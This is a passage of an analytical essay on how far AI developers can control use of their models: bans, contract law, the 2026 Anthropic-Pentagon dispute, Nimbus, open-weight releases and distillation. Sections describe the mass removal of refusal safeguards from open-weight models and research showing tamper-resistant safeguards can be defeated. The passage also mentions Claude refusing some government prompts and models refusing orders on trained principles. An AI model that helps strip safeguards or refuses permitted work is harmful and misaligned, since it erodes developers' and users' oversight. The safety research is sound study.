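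OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian groups and passed information to the authorities. The company doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russians got in by using VPNs, as the Iranians did. The Iranians' first article appeared in July 2025 and their last in October 2026. If they used ChatGPT from the start, OpenAI took about 15 months to stop them.

The ban took away the operators' writing assistant, but the Russians still had their research centre and the Iranians still had their contacts with editors. OpenAI thought the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. A rival's model could do that work too. Exposing the campaigns probably did more damage than the ban, because fact-checkers and governments now know what to look for. It would have done even more if OpenAI had named the publications that ran the Iranian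 articles.

### What the counts leave out

Case studies and totals of banned accounts don't show how much misuse a developer missed. If a developer bans a million accounts for misuse, there may have been 1.1 million such accounts or 10 million. A rise in bans could mean that the developer is catching a larger share of them, or the same share of a growing number.

Developers could estimate how much misuse their filters miss by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no filter had flagged. Meta publishes estimates of this kind for Facebook. But strangers would be reading private conversations, and the sample would have to be very large to find rare misuse. A developer could also hire testers to pose as criminals and count how many of the testers' accounts it closes.

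A developer could also borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. It would search for misuse in two independent ways and see how many accounts turned up in both searches. If one search finds n₁ accounts, the other finds n₂, and m accounts appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that classifiers find 1,000 fraudulent accounts, users report 500, and 100 are on both lists. The developer knows of 1,400 accounts, but the estimated total is 1,000 × 500 / 100 = 5,000, so it has probably missed about 3,600. The true total could well be higher, because fraud that classifiers miss may also be hard for victims to recognize.

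### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Besides banning a fraudster, a developer might want damages, or a court order that binds the fraudster whatever account they use. Henderson and Lemley argue that American courts may well refuse to grant either. When they wrote, in late 2024, no developer had asked a court for these remedies, although users broke the terms constantly.

Software companies usually enforce a licence through copyright, because copying a program outside the terms of its licence infringes the copyright. But American copyright protects only what a human has created. A machine generates the model's outputs, and most developers disclaim ownership of them. An automated process sets the weights. The developer may therefore own no copyright in anything it is trying to control.

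That leaves contract law. Courts usually accept that people agree to a website's terms by using it, as long as the notice is clear. But federal copyright law overrides contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and judges disagree about which ones are. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract is almost never equivalent to copyright. In 2022 one in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions.

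If the New York view prevails, developers will struggle to enforce a ban on using their models' outputs to train rival models, because that ban mostly restricts copying. A ban on fraud is more likely to be enforceable, because it restricts what someone does with the text.

Contracts also bind only the people who agreed to them. If the fraudster passes the emails to an accomplice who has never used Heron, the developer has no contract with the accomplice. Anti-hacking law doesn't help much either, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that someone who is allowed to use a computer system doesn't break the main federal statute just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

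Developers also have their own reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on text from websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly, others might use the ruling against it.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts and had sold access to people who made harmful images. A judge allowed Microsoft to seize the group's website. The case doesn't settle what would happen to a paying customer who only broke the terms, because these defendants had no right to use the system.

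The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that the developer of a hosted model rarely needs a court to enforce its terms. It can refuse service to anyone, and Henderson and Lemley accept that blocking an account works when people need an account to use the model. They also think narrow, specific terms against harmful uses might survive a challenge. One judge they cite distinguished terms a website imposes on everyone from a contract that two experienced companies negotiate. Klyman expects companies to follow a policy even if its legal force is doubtful, because their lawyers dislike risk.

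This reply works well for the software firm, which has a product to protect and can't easily do without its account, but badly for the fraudster, who has only an email address to lose. Prosecutors can still charge the fraudster with fraud. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures, not companies, decide which uses to forbid, and many of those who favor building first and governing use agree.

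### When developers loosen their own terms

A developer can also decide to allow what it used to forbid. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when the company deleted those words. The news site *The Intercept* reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it had wanted clearer, more general rules, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, then its vice president of global affairs, said many people had read the old wording as a blanket ban on uses the company wanted to see. The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

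Google's change went further. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises from its AI principles on February 4, 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer names anything it will not build.

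OpenAI's rule applied to its customers, while Google's pledge applied to Google itself, and a separate document listed the uses Google prohibited for customers. But the pledge had also given Google a simple reason to refuse customers who asked it to build weapons, and Google no longer had that reason after the change.

Neither change is clearly erosion by the test in the opening section. Both companies could still write terms, watch accounts, close them and retrain their models. OpenAI's explanation describes a choice, and nothing it said suggests it was about to lose a customer. Google's explanation comes closer to erosion because it cited competition, though mainly between countries. Anyone who counts on developers to govern later use has reason to worry about choices too, because a developer can keep all its powers and stop wanting to use them. As Klyman notes, developers alone decide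 what counts as acceptable use, so neither company needed anyone else's consent.

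## What happens when the customer is a government

A developer that wants to keep its restrictions may be unable to when its customer is a government. Like any customer, a government can reject the terms and buy elsewhere. It can also write purchasing rules for all its suppliers at once, and it has legal powers that no private buyer has. The US government used all three against Anthropic in 2026, and the lawsuits made an unusual amount of detail public.

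### Two years under Anthropic's terms

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

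Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for government work. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other uses that the commercial policy restricted. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under those two prohibitions for about two years and recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026.

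These prohibitions were purely contractual. Claude Gov lacked the commercial models' filters and had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, it had to train a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would test before anyone used it.

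Suppose an intelligence analyst had used Claude Gov to search the messages of millions of Americans. Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but the analyst's copy would have kept working. Canada was in much the same position with the CIRUS reactor it had supplied to India.

If Anthropic could not interrupt a deployed model, the Pentagon had little reason to fear that it would do so during a battle. But Anthropic's restrictions also protected the public less than the publicity about them suggested, because they worked only as long as the Pentagon chose to obey them.

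### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government buyer use a model for any purpose the law allows. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such language into every department contract for AI services.

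Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, for different reasons. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave, an objection that a better model might remove. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

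Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

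Those threats are hard to reconcile, as the district court later pointed out, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

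On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a four-page memorandum to justify the designation, which relied on two statutes. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed in two courts because challenges under the newer statute can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

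### The ruling in California

On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising official policy. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. Officials began to speak of a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. In his memorandum, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

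The technical case against Anthropic had also largely failed. The memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that it could. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining claim was that officials couldn't trust Anthropic in particular. Judge Lin found this hard to believe because the government was by then discussing how to use the company's Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

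She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and she did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the military on its own terms. She objected to the punishment that went with the choice: the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the label. An article in Lawfare, a national security law website, made the same distinction, arguing that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor."

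### The ruling in Washington

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Neomi Rao. Much of the difference between the outcomes comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on the military's sensitive systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
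| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

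In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. The majority added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin had described one such episode from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem when it learned of it, and nothing suggested malice.

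Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models that are "trapped in amber".

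The two courts were therefore looking at different powers. Judge Lin concentrated on Anthropic's power over a model it had already delivered, and found it had none. The D.C. Circuit looked at the power to change the product, which Anthropic still had over every future version. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different conclusions partly because the judges disagreed about how much the Pentagon's own testing would catch. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before approving it and that nothing in the record explained why this was not enough. Testing can confirm that a model does the tasks the testers thought to try, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to an unusual order during a war.

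The courts disagree on free speech. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. She had strong evidence, because the government said in its own filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If officials believed that, accepting the clause would not have protected the company. On the other hand, Anthropic had argued for AI safety rules for years without losing its clearance, and the government acted only after the company refused the clause.

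### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that a law whose list begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" must use "manipulate" in a similar sense, for acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a widely available summary, has her saying that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the reverse of her position.)

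She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, says it thinks the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors generally less certain of where they stand.

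On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request a week later. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

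The court had not decided on the request by November 20. Morse (2026) wrote that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands. Judge Lin's order removes the wider ban, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

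### The danger of depending on a vendor

The Pentagon's worry about dependence is more serious than its officials' insults might suggest. An army that builds a product into its planning, intelligence work and contractors' software can't replace it quickly, so anyone who can withhold or change the product has some influence over what the army does.

SpaceX influenced how a government could use its service when it refused Ukraine Starlink coverage near Crimea. Even someone who thinks the decision was wise can see why a general would not want to depend on a company's approval.

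A supplier can have this kind of influence without a kill switch. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but a commander with minutes to act would have to phone a company in San Francisco for permission. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it. But a contractor who has been questioned this way may hesitate before using the product in the next operation.

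The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic had already changed its terms several times, mostly to loosen them, but a buyer can't be sure the next change will do the same. The Pentagon also can't protect itself by keeping an old version for ten years, as it might with a truck, because models improve so fast.

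Another difficulty is that the general principles Claude learned in training might lead it to refuse an order that no contract mentions, and the refusal might surprise Anthropic as much as the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Rao calling such a model "a fundamental black box".

This is a good reason to insist on broad terms before relying on a product, to buy from several suppliers, or to demand long notice before a supplier leaves. It's a weaker reason for what the government did to Anthropic. Every leading model is a black box, so switching models does not remove the risk of a surprising refusal. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Concern about dependence is also no reason to stop the housing finance agency from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it for payroll.

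The D.C. Circuit's majority was more sympathetic to a broad exclusion within the military's own supply chain. It thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a complete exclusion to examining every contractor's uses of Claude, which would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon's other suppliers accepted the clause, some with qualifications. xAI agreed in February 2026 to allow all lawful use on classified systems and published no limits of its own.

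OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic and published part of the text the next day. It said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction applies only where other rules require human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. Its main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes could not weaken it. But if a court read "requires" to mean whatever the policy requires at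 the time of use, the Pentagon could loosen the restriction by amending its directive.

On March 2, after an outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an amendment that strengthened the surveillance clause. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment covers personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, which matters because American agencies can often buy data they would need a warrant to collect. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract change to use the system. The amendment does restrict something the law might otherwise allow, but the word "intentionally" weakens it, since an analyst looking for foreigners may sweep in many Americans without intending to.

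OpenAI argued that its real protection was technical. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on them and involve staff with security clearances. If that works as described, OpenAI can see and stop more than Anthropic ever could, even though OpenAI's contract has weaker wording. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memorandum that the district court quotes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they don't know what OpenAI's staff are allowed to see or what would happen if one of them objected during an operation.

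The news site The Information reported that Google signed a classified agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported text, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the veto clause leaves Google little to enforce, so the wording on surveillance and weapons reads more as a shared expectation than as a limit.

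| Developer | Limit on surveillance | Limit on autonomous weapons | Means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Prohibited mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only; no view of use |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Only where law or policy requires human control | Contract, the company's own safeguards and cleared staff |
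| Google (as reported) | "Should not be used" for it | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | No veto over lawful decisions |
| xAI | None published | None published | None published |

In February, press reports described Claude as the only leading model available on the Pentagon's classified networks. By May, the Pentagon had announced agreements for those networks with several companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

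### The clause for civilian agencies

The government also tried to make similar terms standard outside the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. It also barred systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

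The March draft's ban on refusals would have gone further than the Pentagon's demand. An any-lawful-use clause removes restrictions from the contract, but a model may still decline a request because of its training. Under the draft, that refusal could have been a breach. If a reseller offered Heron to a benefits office and Heron refused to guess which applicants were lying, the reseller might have been held responsible for a decision that Heron's developer made during training. Developers would have needed a special version for the government or a way to switch off much of what they had taught the model.

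GSA dropped both requirements from its second draft in June, after many companies had criticised the first, though it may also have had other reasons. The second draft was not binding, and its wording would not by itself have prevented an agency from asking for any lawful use in a particular contract, but it no longer required every supplier to accept that term. An agency can replace one company that refuses a term, but if it insists on the term with the whole market, it may have fewer products to buy.

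### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

A company has more freedom when the government is not its own. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products once and found no evidence of a breach.

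Microsoft opened a second review and examined its own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it was buying. Microsoft did not read the unit's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, and on September 25 Microsoft said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit. It continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

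Microsoft enforced its terms against a foreign military without help from a court. It could do so because, unlike Anthropic, it still ran the computers. But it had not discovered the use itself, and it acted only after journalists with sources inside the unit had investigated. The effect on surveillance was probably small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

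### The Nimbus contract

Amazon had reportedly accepted terms that would make it hard to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners described finance ministry documents that included a final version of the agreement. According to those documents, the companies may not suspend the government's service or restrict how it uses their products, even when a use breaks their ordinary terms. If they did, they would face financial penalties and legal action for breach of contract.

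Israeli officials had apparently foreseen that employees, shareholders or activists might press the companies to withdraw. They dealt with this risk before they moved their data, when three large American companies wanted the business. Microsoft also bid and lost, and the Guardian's sources said its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands.

Google disputes this account, saying that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy apply to Nimbus and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Both accounts could be partly true if the policy formally applies but the contract rules out loss of access, the usual penalty for breaking it. The customer would then have much less reason to comply.

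### Contract, replaceability and pressure

Three things weakened these companies' say over use, and they call for different remedies. It helps to imagine each dispute without one of them.

A better contract might have let Anthropic detect forbidden surveillance, either by giving it the right to inspect records or by having Claude Gov run on computers where Anthropic could see the prompts. It would not have strengthened Anthropic's position on February 27, because the Pentagon wanted new terms and was not accused of breaking the existing ones. Google and Amazon are a clearer example of losing control by contract. Before the service began, they apparently signed away the right to cut off a customer, which counts as a choice rather than erosion under the test in the opening section.

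If Anthropic had had no rivals, the Pentagon would have had to think harder about rejecting its two restrictions. It put up with them while it wanted Claude more than it minded them. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows what had changed, and the agreements with OpenAI and xAI proved him right about the vendors, though not about how quickly the Pentagon could switch. This part of the story fits the definition of erosion, because a powerful customer accepted Anthropic's terms in 2024 and Anthropic could no longer get it to accept them by 2026. Microsoft's case is similar, except that the customer left after a ban instead of before one.

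Without the government's pressure, Anthropic would have lost only one large customer, as usually happens when a supplier and a buyer can't agree. Instead, it faced a ban by every agency and a designation that frightened its other clients. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. No private buyer could have done this to a supplier. The government also had other means of pressure. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its Fable model.

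A government has such powers from the day a model is released, but its reasons for using them grow with time. Nobody would have threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act over the chatbots of 2022, which could do little that an army needed. Once a model is useful enough for officials to call its capabilities "exquisite", they care much more about who sets its limits. A developer that waits until then to argue about those limits will be dealing with a customer that depends more on the model and has less patience.

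## What happens when weights are released or rivals catch up

Once a developer has published its model's weights, a government that dislikes the developer's terms can download the weights, as anyone else can, and run the model on its own computers without needing to threaten the company. Someone who steals unpublished weights can do the same. If a rival builds an equally good model, people can do without the original developer.

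### What a developer can do after release

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights under a licence that forbids using the model to track people, then hears that a security firm is doing so. It can sue the firm for breach or terminate the firm's licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, requires users who have broken its terms to delete the model once Meta ends the agreement. The developer can also ask websites to remove copies of the model. It can stop publishing new versions, or offer them only to customers it trusts.

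Cloud companies may be able to limit some uses of released models. The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips, so many people rent access from a cloud company, which can review requests and close accounts much as the host of a closed model can. But the cloud company enforces its own terms, and the security firm can avoid it by buying chips or choosing a smaller model.

None of this restores the developer's power to see, stop or change what people do with their own copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities. Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict their use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot remotely disable a copy on someone else's computer.

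Some licences leave the developer no limits on use to enforce. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose.

No developer appears to have taken anyone to court for breaking a use restriction in an open-weight licence. This may be partly because users comply, but a developer that can't see how its model is used will also miss most breaches. When Meta learned of a breach from the press in 2024, it objected but took no other visible action.

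### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta announced the first Llama model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers, who had to agree to non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights. The torrent kept working because people were downloading the file in pieces from one another's computers, not from a single website. Within about two weeks of the leak, programmers had Llama running on ordinary laptops.

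Takedown requests of this kind rely on copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. The leak made that question almost irrelevant, because even with a valid request, Meta could get only the copies it found on cooperative websites removed.

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, with an acceptable-use policy that banned military uses and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence, which they described in a June 2024 paper. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, and that one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's own spending on AI.

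Meta may well have been right on both points, but the researchers still had the model. Reuters found the breach in a published paper, so a team that had not published its work would probably have gone unnoticed.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to the military ban for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It also made exceptions for close allies. Until then, American contractors had needed Meta's permission, which the Chinese researchers had gone without. Like the old export controls on encryption, the ban worked best on companies that could lose business by breaking it.

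The exception doesn't count as erosion under the test in the opening section, because Meta chose to make it and could have kept the ban. The Chinese use doesn't count as later erosion either, because Meta could not prevent it from the day the weights became public. Meta gave up its say over Llama 2 by publishing it, whereas it lost its say over the first Llama through a leak.

### Altered models

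Some people who download an open-weight model change its weights so that it stops refusing requests, and many then publish the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers.

For the first 22 months, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. Then a tool appeared that automated work that had previously taken some expertise, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing altered models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

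Repackaging makes takedowns much less useful. One account had published 936 repackaged copies before its page disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that copies derived from them are still in circulation. But three accounts produced 52 percent of all the repackaged copies, so a website could slow the spread more by acting against a few such accounts than by pursuing a thousand producers. The developer could ask the website to do this but could not require it.

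10a Labs gives no download figures, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A typical altered model had far fewer downloads than the average, because a few models had so many. The tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million, so the top ten together had more than 25 million, or about a seventh of the total. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one user or automated system may fetch the same model many times. The two studies used different methods to decide what counted as an altered model, so comparing their totals doesn't show a trend.

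Downloading an altered model also doesn't mean that someone did harm with it. Novelists want models that will write violent scenes, and security testers want models that will discuss attacks. To learn what people use altered models for, 10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended them. It classed 25 percent as openly malicious, meaning that people had built them for things like fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. A language model did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy, so the 25 percent is only a rough guide.

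The number of these programs began growing before the automated tool appeared. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase came as altered models became easy to install through a popular software catalogue. Most programmers apparently wanted a model they could install with one command and had little use for hundreds of new ones. Companies that run such catalogues therefore have some influence over use, though they can't recall a model someone has already installed.

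### Safeguards that survive alteration

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to strip out the safeguards during training and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported promising results with this method. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested it again and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat the protection. The developer has to anticipate every method of removal because an attacker can keep trying until one works.

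Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained models on the rest. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, a far better result than earlier methods had achieved, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, and a determined group could train a model for longer than the researchers did.

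Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers about a particular virus without making the model a worse writer. But finding security flaws is much closer to ordinary programming, and a model that has learned nothing about flaws would also be poor at fixing them.

Filtering the training data lasts best of the safeguards that researchers have tried on open-weight models. But the developer must choose what to leave out before it trains the model, so it can't easily add this safeguard afterwards.

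### Leaks and theft

A developer can lose control of weights it never meant to publish. The first Llama leaked through people Meta had approved. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a model the company had supplied privately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face take the model down. The model was old, so Mistral had little to gain from contesting the leak.

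In both cases the developer itself had handed over the weights. No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of its best closed model's weights, though a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that theft and espionage are long-standing methods now used alongside newer ones aimed at AI.

Thieves can also take the knowledge needed to build a model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen designs for chips or data centres can help a rival train a model sooner, though they don't provide a working one. Prosecution may deter other engineers, but it can't remove the knowledge a rival has already gained.

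### Distillation

A company that can't get a model's weights can still copy some of what the model does. In distillation, the company sends the model a huge number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's hosted model usually breaks the terms of use, and companies that do it spread the requests over many fake accounts to avoid detection.

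In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese developers and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
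|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

According to Anthropic, the seventh company, SenseTime, got at least some of its data by buying records of other people's Claude conversations from resellers. Closing SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped those purchases.

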